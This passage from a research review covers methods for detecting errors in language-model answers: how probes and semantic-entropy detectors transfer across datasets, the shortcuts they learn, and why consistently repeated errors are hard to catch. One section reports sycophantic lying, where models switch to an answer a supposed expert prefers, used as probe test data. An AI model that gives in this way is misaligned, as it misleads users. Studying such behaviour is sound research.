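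Other experiments also found transfer close to chance. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained linear probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets and tested them on the third. The AUROC was 0.55 on trivia, 0.57 on GSM8K and 0.51 on MedQA, a set of medical questions. Linear probes trained and tested on just one of these datasets scored 0.70 to 0.78, though for a somewhat smaller model, Qwen3 8B. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest that the datasets differ too much in answer format and type of error for the probes to transfer. Trivia answers are brief, GSM8K answers are worked solutions and MedQA answers are multiple-choice.

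Detectors can also transfer poorly between datasets with similar formats. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained non-linear accuracy probes on TriviaQA for three small models. They tested the probes on questions from HaluEval, a benchmark for hallucination detection, and PopQA, which asks about many little-known people and things.

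| Model | TriviaQA, as in training | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Qwen's probe had the smallest drop, but it was also the weakest on TriviaQA. The Llama probe had a higher AUROC on both new datasets, so judging detectors by their drop alone would wrongly rank Qwen's first.

The models also responded with requests for clarification far more often on PopQA than on TriviaQA, because many PopQA questions are ambiguous. The marking program counted these requests as wrong answers. A probe that had learned to recognise false claims would not necessarily give a request for clarification a high error score, so some of the drop may come from a change in what counts as an error. Bhandari and colleagues did not fit ordinary probes to HaluEval or PopQA, so their results don't show how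 well a probe would do on either dataset if it were trained on that dataset.

### Changes in difficulty, language and instructions

Several tests change one aspect of the questions while keeping others roughly the same. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained probes on one mathematics dataset and tested them on another, using GSM8K and the much harder OlympiadBench. It measured accuracy on the problems that the system did not decline to answer. Probes trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as probes trained on OlympiadBench itself, and the gap was only slightly larger in the other direction. In both directions, the transferred probes beat every comparison method that did not use a trained probe.

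*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found a similar pattern with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, in both ranking and calibration. Their probabilities were less accurate on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, as one would expect if harder problems mainly raised the error rate. A change in the error rate alone makes probabilities less accurate without affecting the ranking. Transfer between logic puzzles and mathematics was unreliable, even though both require multi-step reasoning.

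*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) compared detectors for six models on the same 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation. A detector tested in a language it wasn't trained in always did worse than one trained in that language, though the size of the drop varied with the model and the direction of transfer. Detectors generally transferred better for models built for many languages than for models built mainly for Arabic.

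Alansari and colleagues' detectors used token probabilities and measures of how hidden states change between layers. Token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic, so a detector fitted to English would have received inputs on the wrong scale. They therefore rescaled the features separately for each language. Rescaling needs no labels, but it does need a batch of answers in the new language. Their results show how well detectors transfer after this adjustment.

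Instructions can also affect how well a probe transfers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on statements with no instructions, then tested them on prompts that asked the model to judge whether a statement was correct. Probes for arithmetic statements were fairly robust, but probes for factual statements often did much worse. A company that adds a sentence to its chatbot's instructions could weaken a detector even if its customers keep asking the same questions.

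### Ready-made statements are easier to judge

The last experiment used truth probes, which are trained to distinguish true statements from false ones, all written by people or programs. These probes often transfer better than probes trained on a model's own answers, but their task differs in two ways.

The first is the source of the falsehoods. Someone can create a false statement by changing "Madrid is in Spain" to "Madrid is in Peru". A model that has learned where Madrid is can detect this mistake. When a model makes an error of its own, it may lack the knowledge to detect it. Kadavath and colleagues found that models could more easily evaluate answers written by smaller models, which also suggests that a model's own errors are harder to detect.

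Someone writing true and false statements for a dataset can give them the same length and form, and can make exactly half of them false. A model's right and wrong answers may differ in length, style and topic, and the share of wrong answers changes from one dataset to another. A truth probe can therefore transfer well between matched sets of statements and still be poor at detecting a model's errors.

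In a 2023 paper, Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes for Llama 2 on comparisons of two numbers and tested them on statements about the English meanings of Spanish words. The probes were 97% accurate for both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording could explain this, using a classifier that had access only to the words. The classifier scored 49% on the same test, so the probes must have used something other than the wording.

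In another of their tests, the probes were trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and tested on statements of the form "x is smaller than y". Accuracy fell to 7% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for the larger one. A probe that had learned to detect whether the first number is larger would behave like the smaller model's probe. That rule identifies true statements in the training data but false ones in the test data, an extreme case of concept shift.

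Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on a wider range of statements, which were true or false by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, within works of fiction or as moral judgments. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

The same probes almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. To collect examples, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. These were the model's own answers, given under pressure that was absent from the training statements. Probes trained on sycophantic lying also failed on the ordinary statements.

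Even training on ready-made answers doesn't guarantee good transfer. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on TruthfulQA's supplied answers scored 0.73 to 0.97 on that dataset. Their average scores across datasets of science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims were only 0.39 to 0.66. On HaluEval they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rank true answers as more likely to be false. Probes fitted to HaluEval reached 0.99, which shows that the information needed to detect false answers was present, but the TruthfulQA probes had learned a pattern that didn't work on that dataset.

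### What predicts the size of the drop

A high in-distribution AUROC does not predict a small drop on new kinds of question. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments, the assessor beat the probe on trivia, but its AUROC fell far more than the probe's on most new datasets. Similarity between tasks is a better guide if it takes into account the steps needed to reach an answer and the form of the answer, as well as the subject. A probe trained on trivia did better on arithmetic than on Olympic medals, even though medals are closer to trivia in subject.

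More varied training data usually helps. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained probes on their narrower datasets and found that probes trained on trivia, which covers many topics, transferred best overall.

Probes also tend to transfer better in larger models. Kadavath and colleagues found that AUROC on new tasks generally rose with model size, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between more pairs of datasets than probes on smaller models. But its trivia probe scored 0.50 on GSM8K, the lowest of the six models, so size did not help with every shift. None of these tests used a model close in capability to the strongest of late 2026.

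Ying and colleagues found a much more precise predictor. If w₁ contains the weights of the transferred probe, w₂ contains the weights of a probe fitted to the new dataset, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the new dataset, their measure is

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Cosine similarity adjusted with the covariance matrix explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets. Ordinary cosine similarity, which compares the weights without that matrix, explained 56%. The measures differ because hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Two probes with very different weights can still rank answers alike if their weights agree in the directions where hidden states vary most. This may also explain why the TruthfulQA probes ranked HaluEval answers backwards, although the cosine similarity between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval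 directions was close to zero.

The measure has the same formula as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new dataset. In these experiments, the probes fitted to each dataset were almost perfect, so a transferred probe whose scores agreed with theirs had to be accurate too. The measure therefore describes how a transfer failed or succeeded, but users can't predict a failure with it, because calculating it requires a probe fitted to marked answers from the new dataset. Anyone who has those answers can measure the drop directly.

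## What trained detectors learn

Transfer tests measure how much worse a supervised detector does on new questions, but not what it learned from its training questions. To investigate that, researchers have compared detectors with simpler methods. If a trivial rule scores as well as a detector, the detector may have learned a shortcut. If a classifier that uses only the model's output does as well, the detector gains nothing from using the model's hidden states.

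### A shortcut in RAGTruth

Dubanowska and colleagues, whose detectors fell close to chance on new datasets, also examined why published detectors score well on RAGTruth. RAGTruth's business-description task is called data-to-text because the prompt supplies the information as structured data.

They wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and accepts all others, whatever the answer says. They compared it with a probe that predicts semantic entropy and with two other methods, SAPLMA and ReDeEP. ReDeEP measures how strongly the model's attention draws on the supplied text and how much the model's layers add from what it learned in training. It has one version for single tokens and one for longer chunks. The table gives the AUROC on answers from Llama 2 7B, with all three tasks combined.

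| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| Flag every data-to-text answer | 0.712 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, tokens | 0.732 |
| ReDeEP, chunks | 0.746 |

The rule works because the tasks have very different error rates. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Among the test answers, the rates were 82%, 35% and 34%.

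The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it accepts. If each task has the same number of test answers, the rule flags 54% of the wrong answers and accepts 88% of the right ones, which gives the reported 0.712. In the geography and chemistry example, the detector that used only the topic got its AUROC of 0.74 in the same way.

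A detector could match the rule's score by detecting real errors, so the similar totals don't prove that it uses the shortcut. The results for separate tasks are stronger evidence. The table gives them for the token version of ReDeEP.

| Model | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
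| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For every model, the combined score is higher than the score on any single task. With Llama 2 7B, ReDeEP tends to rank data-to-text answers the wrong way round. SAPLMA also scored higher overall (0.75) than on the separate tasks (0.55 to 0.60) when Dubanowska and colleagues ran it themselves on Llama 2 7B. Some real ability to detect errors remains, especially with Llama 2 13B, but much of the combined score comes from telling the tasks apart.

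The type of prompt is easy to identify from a model's hidden states. A linear probe on the last layer of Llama 2 7B identified the data-to-text prompts, which contain JSON data, with an AUROC of 1.0.

ReDeEP has a few settings that its users tune for each dataset, though it does not fit thousands of weights to marked answers. Dubanowska and colleagues tested it with Llama 3 8B on Dolly, another dataset of answers based on supplied text. It scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly. With settings tuned on RAGTruth, it scored 0.50, which is no better than ranking the answers at random.

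The fault lies in the combined score rather than in RAGTruth, whose creators reported results for each task separately.

### Negated statements

A truth probe can also learn a property that coincides with truth only in its training statements. Dubanowska and colleagues report that SAPLMA, a probe originally trained on ready-made true and false statements, fell to chance accuracy when Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) changed the test statements slightly, for instance by negating them. Levinstein and Herrmann suggested that the probe had learned another property, such as whether a sentence is true and contains no negation.

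If none of the training sentences contains a negation, no amount of such data could distinguish being true from being both true and free of negation. The two properties differ on a sentence such as "Madrid is not in Peru", which is true but contains a negation. A probe that had learned the combined property would call every negated sentence false. If half the negated sentences are true, its accuracy on them would be 50%.

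A probe that detected only whether two words belong together would score close to 0% on negated statements, rather than 50%. It would label "Madrid is not in Spain" true, because Madrid and Spain go together, and "Madrid is not in Peru" false. The drop to chance therefore fits the combined property better than word association, though a mixture of several properties could also produce it.

CCS, which fits a probe to pairs of statements without truth labels, has a similar weakness. If each pair consists of a statement and its negation, a probe that detects negation satisfies the CCS loss perfectly, because exactly one statement in each pair contains a negation. According to Dubanowska and colleagues, later researchers found that CCS probes do identify negated sentences.

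### What hidden states add to the output

A probe may detect errors well only because it picks up something the output already shows, such as a low token probability. To measure what hidden states add, researchers can train one detector on the output alone and another on both the output and the hidden states, then compare their AUROC. Both detectors learn from labelled answers, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the labels help.

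*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) makes this comparison on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, a model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its standard catalogue identifier, such as CWE-79. An answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. In the second, the model answers multiple-choice questions.

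Their output baseline uses the prompt text, the answer, the answer's length and format, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated answers. For the identifier task, it also uses the model's stated confidence. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

| Model | Task | Hidden states alone | Output baseline | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Identifiers | 0.9438 | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
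| Llama 3.1 8B | Identifiers | 0.9148 | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Multiple choice | 0.8292 | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 0.7916 | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are too large to attribute to chance, but most are small. When used alone, the hidden states do best on the identifier task, but that is also where they add least to the output. Reporting only the AUROC of 0.94 for Qwen's hidden states would overstate their value to someone who already has the output.

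The gain depends on how much of the model's response the baseline includes. In the multiple-choice task, Llama usually explains its choice, but the baseline in the table includes only the text of the option it selected. When Li, Ma and Wang added the full response to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387.

The gains also look more alike as a share of the room left for improvement. On the identifier task, Qwen's baseline is only 0.0111 short of a perfect score, and hidden states close 14% of that gap, the same share as for Llama. On multiple choice, with the full response in the baseline, hidden states close 16% of the gap for Qwen and 17% for Llama.

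These results may understate the value of hidden states on unfamiliar questions. A detector using only the identifier achieves an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, but the same identifiers can appear in both the training and test data, so a detector can memorise which ones are fake. Memorisation would not help with a new identifier, whereas the hidden states might. Li, Ma and Wang acknowledge that their data do not show how well the detectors would work on unseen identifiers.

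#### Reading the model's own verdict

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) used a simpler output score. Its models read premises and a proposed conclusion, then answered YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. The score is the margin, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. It requires no labels and ranks conclusions in the same way as the version of P(True) without solved examples. The test has 600 valid conclusions and 600 made invalid by a single change in meaning.

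The smallest model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its answers didn't separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. Its margins still tended to be larger for valid conclusions. The table compares the margin with a linear probe, which Villuri and colleagues tested on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. Accuracy is for a model restricted to answering YES or NO. The differences are calculated from unrounded values.

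| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | AUROC, margin | AUROC, probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| 4B | 92% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| 8B | 94% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

Comparing with the written answers alone would overstate the smallest model's hidden knowledge, because most of it was already in the output probabilities. All the margins were above the threshold of zero, so the output probabilities always favoured YES. When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold by a constant fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, and changed the ranking much less than it changed the threshold. Kadavath and colleagues had also found that solved examples mainly improve the calibration of P(True).

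The probe's score of 0.964 also overstates how well it checks logic. Villuri and colleagues trained another probe on hidden states from prompts with the conclusion but no premises. It still reached 0.817, even though validity can't be judged without the premises. It detected negated conclusions particularly well, with an AUROC of 0.933. When the invalid conclusion only swapped the roles of two things, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the one with premises reached 0.915. The main probe therefore detected something about the logic, but it also benefited from how plausible each conclusion sounded.

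A second task removed this clue. The model read a list of moves on a grid and judged a proposed final position. Each false position was the correct answer to another question, so the position alone gave no information. With two or three moves, the smallest model's margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe had 0.704. With four to six moves, the AUROCs were 0.538 and 0.581. The probe's advantage was largest on a task that the model could only partly solve, so the tiny differences between probe and margin for the larger models on logic may not hold on harder problems.

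On the logic task, the 4-billion-parameter model made 82 errors, and the probe gave the correct verdict on 63% of them. Hidden states can therefore help where the model's own answer is wrong. But the task involved judging supplied conclusions, and Villuri and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters.

#### Reading the text of the answer

In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues had the models write conclusions themselves, which is closer to ordinary use. They compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it looked complete. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier scored 0.947 on new logical structures under strict marking, while the probe scored 0.818. Adding the hidden states to the visible features brought no improvement. The models often failed by writing fragments, so anyone could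 see many of the errors without access to the model.

The labels also affected the result. Villuri and colleagues first marked answers by counting shared keywords, which gave 15.7% correct. Strict marking by two stronger language models gave only 5.5%. With the keyword labels, the visible features scored 0.870 and the hidden states 0.856. Keyword labels depend partly on how an answer is worded, so a probe can predict them from the wording without detecting whether the answer is right. The probe still predicted the labels on new logical structures because the same marking rule applied there. A successful transfer test therefore doesn't show that a probe has learned to detect errors if the training and test labels share the same fault.

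#### Reading the question

A detector can also appear to recognise errors when it has learned which questions are hard. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examined this in three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using probes that read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes anything.

A trained detector may use the date of the event in the question as a shortcut. Models usually fail on events after their training data ends, and questions about such events often mention a recent year. If a dataset mixes these questions with easy older ones, a detector can predict most errors from the year. Kazei therefore built a set of 784 questions that also includes some about obscure older facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards. Qwen3 1.7B got about two thirds of these obscure older questions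 wrong.

Kazei compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that did not use hidden states. These classifiers used the question's words, simple measurements of its text, its subject or its expected difficulty. For Qwen, the probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier. On the obscure questions alone, it was 2.5 points less accurate. Both differences were within the variation between parts of the data.

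On PopQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B was 24.9 points more accurate than the best classifier without hidden states, compared with a margin of 4.4 points for Qwen. On TriviaQA, Llama's margin was about 2.2 times Qwen's. Model size does not explain the gap, because a larger Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA.

Llama's probe also transferred well between datasets in Kazei's tests, keeping about 81% of its margin over always guessing the most common outcome, whereas transfer collapsed for Qwen and Gemma 2 2B. Kazei suggests this may be because Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly in earlier tests. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the comparison covers only three model families, which also differ in other ways.

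Refusals can affect these comparisons because many datasets count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. An upcoming refusal may be easier for a probe to detect than an upcoming mistake, since a refusal is something the model is about to do, while correctness also depends on facts about the world. On Kazei's questions, Qwen's probe was 7.4 points more accurate at distinguishing refusals from wrong answers than the best classifier without hidden states, and Gemma's was 16.3 points more accurate. Refusals do not explain most of the advantage of Llama's probe, though, because about 83% of it remained when Kazei excluded them from the test.

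#### What is left after these checks

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, probes on that model's own hidden states did no better than probes on another model's. The researchers suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right, so a probe that learns which questions are generally hard does well for any of them.

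Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, compared probes with the model's confidence in its output. Controlling for this confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. The rest could not be recovered from the output, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

The studies above show that probes and output scores often contain the same information. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated when a trained detector relies on this shared information and when it uses something else. They trained ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them.

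The questions came from three collections. MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects, MedMCQA covers medicine, and the third consists of generated arithmetic problems such as "What is 48213 * 87?" MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each had a four-option and a ten-option version, while MedMCQA had only a four-option version, making five datasets in total.

Each topic went entirely into the training set or the test set. The test topics were computer science, history and philosophy for MMLU-Pro, and ophthalmology, physiology and skin for MedMCQA. For arithmetic, the test set contained multiplication by a one-digit number, while the training set contained multiplication by longer numbers and all the addition and subtraction. Yax and colleagues chose the topics so that the models were about equally accurate on both sets, which means a change in the overall error rate can't explain most of their results.

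#### Accuracy and consistency

A model that answers a multiple-choice question assigns a probability to each option. Yax and colleagues define its accuracy on the question as the probability of the correct option:

accuracy = p(correct option)

This is the share of correct answers the model would give if asked the same question many times, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. It resembles the soft labels for P(IK), which Kadavath and colleagues estimated from 30 answers per question.

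Output consistency measures how strongly the probabilities concentrate on one option, whether or not that option is correct. For M options with probabilities p₁ to p_M,

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

The entropy H is largest, at ln M, when all M options are equally likely, and consistency is then 0. Consistency is 1 when one option has all the probability. The table gives four examples, each with four options, and lists the correct option first.

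| Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the first three rows, accuracy and consistency fall together. The last row shows a repeated error, where the model almost always gives the same wrong answer. Its accuracy is therefore close to 0, but its consistency is as high as in the first row.

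Each option in these questions has its own meaning, so H is the semantic entropy of the model's answer. Consistency is this entropy reversed and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A detector that follows consistency therefore gives the same ranking as semantic entropy among questions with the same number of options.

#### Training

The training method resembles P(IK). Yax and colleagues added a linear probe to the end of each model and small trainable additions to its layers. The model reads a question and its options, and the probe outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training brings this number as close as possible to the original model's accuracy. The trained copy can no longer answer questions, so a user would need both the copy and the original.

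As a baseline, Yax and colleagues asked the untrained models to state their chance of being right as a percentage. On the test topics, these percentages had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73, and the correlation improved for every model and dataset. Some of the improvement may come from replacing written percentages with a probe rather than from the training.

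A capable model usually gives consistent answers when it is right, so a detector could reach a high correlation with accuracy by tracking either accuracy or consistency. This applies even to the correlation of 0.73 on new topics, which would normally count as successful transfer.

#### What the predictions followed

Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with both quantities. The table gives the correlations for Qwen3.5 9B on two sets of test topics.

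| Training and test data | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, four options | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy, even though training had rewarded only accuracy. The model predicted high accuracy when it reliably chose the right option, but also for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. A graph of predictions against accuracy is therefore U-shaped, with high predictions at both ends.

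The detector's predictions of the model's accuracy on these questions never fell below 25%, although the actual accuracy on many of them was close to zero. A rule based on consistency would produce this minimum, because accuracy is exactly 25% when the model's probability is spread evenly over four options, and the rule predicts higher accuracy as the probability becomes more concentrated. A detector that recognised repeated errors would have to predict values below 25%.

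The other models mostly showed the same pattern. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the correlation with consistency was on average 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. Multiplication by one digit resembles the other arithmetic in the training set, whereas ophthalmology is a different subject from surgery or psychiatry. To test this explanation, they ran every trained model on the test questions from all five dataset variants.

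| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five variants | −0.13 |

The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on other subjects. Models trained on the other subjects tracked consistency even on arithmetic, so arithmetic questions don't by themselves make accuracy easier to predict. To predict accuracy, a model also needs to have been trained on similar questions.

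Yax and colleagues then measured how far each of the 38,581 test questions was from the training data. They used a separate model to convert every question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated each test question's average distance to the 100 nearest training questions. Predictions tended to be nearer to accuracy for questions close to the training data and nearer to consistency for questions farther away. The correlation between distance and this difference was 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation. Distance is a useful general guide but a poor way to tell which quantity a detector is following on any particular question.

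#### How the two patterns develop

Yax and colleagues found that the models' predictions began to follow consistency early in training. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, predictions for the training questions later came to match accuracy almost perfectly, while predictions for the test topics continued to follow consistency. This suggests that the extra training taught the models how well they did on the particular questions they had seen, and that this knowledge did not extend to new subjects.

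Yax and colleagues compare a trained detector to an outside observer who learns a person's strengths from past results. The observer might learn that someone is good at chemistry and poor at law, but would know little about their ability in history. Consistency, by contrast, can be measured in any subject because it comes from how the model responds to the current question.

They also checked whether the probes simply copied consistency from the output probabilities, which the model computes from its last layer. To do this, they retrained all the models with the probe halfway through the layers. Predictions were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.55, but still followed consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA. On arithmetic, the preference for accuracy shrank from 0.27 to 0.02. Information about consistency is therefore available well before the output. However, training could change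 the layers below the probe, so this doesn't show that the original models had the same information at that point.

### What this means for unfamiliar questions

If the results of Yax and colleagues hold more widely, a supervised detector can use what the labels taught it about the model's strengths and weaknesses on familiar questions, but relies on the consistency of the model's answers on unfamiliar ones. The labels can help it recognise some repeated errors. Semantic entropy measures consistency without labels.

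If a trained detector relies on consistency in a new subject, its AUROC there has the same ceiling as that of any detector based on disagreement. If half the wrong answers in that subject are repeated errors, its AUROC cannot exceed 0.75. Training it on more labelled mistakes from other subjects would not raise that ceiling as long as it still relied on consistency.

The labels could still help estimate the probability that an answer is right. They can show how often highly consistent answers were right in the training data, which semantic entropy alone does not, but this share may differ in the new subject.

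This explanation fits two earlier results. Orgad and colleagues found that transferred probes rarely beat a simple score from token logits, as one would expect if both mostly reflected the model's confidence in its answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their trivia probes transferred better to other factual datasets than an assessor given only the question's text. The assessor could learn which topics were hard but could not measure consistency, whereas a probe may be able to do both. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not compare their probes with semantic entropy or token entropy, so their results don't show whether the probes detected anything that those measures miss.

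Those trivia probes might have failed on GSM8K for the same reason. At the end of a question that takes several steps to solve, the model has not yet worked out an answer, so its hidden state may contain little information about how consistent the final answer will be. No experiment has tested this directly.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. This offers a reason why repeated errors are hard to detect from inside a model. When wrong answers come from things the model associates with the subject of the question, their hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers, so standard detectors miss them. Wrong answers without such an association form separate clusters, which detectors can identify reliably.

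Yax and colleagues similarly argue that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and that errors it makes very consistently may be undetectable from its internal states. Their experiments don't establish such a general limit. In tests by Villuri and colleagues, a probe trained on other logical structures corrected more than half of a model's mistakes, and Kazei found that the probe for Llama 3.2 3B transferred well between datasets. Both results suggest that some models' hidden states contain more information than their output does, but neither shows that the probes recognised repeated errors in an unfamiliar subject.

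The evidence from Yax and colleagues also comes from a narrow setting. Their models chose between supplied options without writing out their reasoning, and the probe made its prediction before the model had answered. A detector that reads a complete answer has more information and might behave differently. Only the arithmetic test questions were close to the probe's training data, so the evidence for an effect of distance depends partly on one kind of question. The paper reports correlations rather than AUROC, so it is difficult to estimate how many more errors a user would miss on unfamiliar questions. All ten models are far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, and Yax and colleagues compressed them to fit on a single graphics processor.

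## Where detectors without labels fail

A detector based on disagreement misses more of a model's errors when more of them are repeated errors. Detectors without labels can also fail when the questions change, even though they have no labelled training data to overfit.

### Sorting errors by repeated answers

Orgad and colleagues had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each TriviaQA question 30 times at temperature 1, then sorted the questions into types based on the answers. The table shows three of these types, with examples from Mistral-7b-instruct. The last column gives the discrete semantic entropy of the listed answers.

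| Type | Rule | Example | Answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer at least half the time | Welsh town that became a World Heritage Site in 2000 | Caerleon 29 times, Blaenavon (right) once | 0.15 |
| Two competing answers | One right and one wrong answer, at least five times each and at similar rates | Letter missing from the names of all US states | Q (right) 15 times, X 15 times | 0.69 |
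| Many answers | More than ten different answers | Author of the 2013 novel *The Kill List* | Frederick Forsyth (right) once, 21 other names | 3.0 |

Two other types of error are refusals and wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right. Together, all the types account for 96% of Mistral-7b-instruct's errors on TriviaQA, though the paper doesn't give a separate figure for each.

If Mistral gives the wrong answer "Caerleon" 29 times in 30, there is a 71% chance that ten samples will all agree. The semantic entropy is then 0, and any threshold that caught the error would also reject every right answer.

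Consistently incorrect answers can be hard to identify even with labels. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to distinguish each type from all the others. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many answers but only 0.59 to 0.67 for consistently incorrect answers. The probes identified consistently incorrect answers better on Winobias (0.79 to 0.90) and mathematics (0.69 to 0.91).

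Hidden states can still help if the model gives the right answer at least once when it answers a question repeatedly. Among the consistently incorrect TriviaQA questions where this happened, Mistral-7b-instruct's answer at temperature 0 was right 11% of the time. When an accuracy probe chose from the model's 30 answers to each question instead, its choice was right 53% of the time.

### How well detectors find repeated errors

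In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on repeated errors. They counted an error as repeated if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's answer at temperature 0. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a collection of science questions. For each model and question collection, they made two sets of answers with the same number of errors. One set mixed right answers with repeated errors, and the other mixed right answers with errors that varied.

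The table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) without solved examples | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy, which needs no labels, did almost as well as the probes on errors that vary, but scored about 0.3 lower on repeated errors. Its low score on repeated errors is largely due to how Tan and colleagues selected them. They included only errors where the samples agreed, whereas some of the right answers varied and so received higher error scores.

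P(True) also needs no labels, but it does better than chance on repeated errors. Detectors that miss these errors therefore do so because they rely on disagreement, not because they lack labels.

In the work of Yax and colleagues, trained detectors mostly tracked consistency on unfamiliar subjects. The probe trained on the other dataset scored 0.75, which shows that hidden states also contain some sign of repeated errors that carries over between two collections of factual questions. But every wrong answer in its training data was a repeated error, so consistency would not have helped it tell right answers from wrong ones. An ordinary training set contains both kinds of error, and a probe trained on it might learn to detect mainly the easier kind.

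### Repeated errors in stronger models

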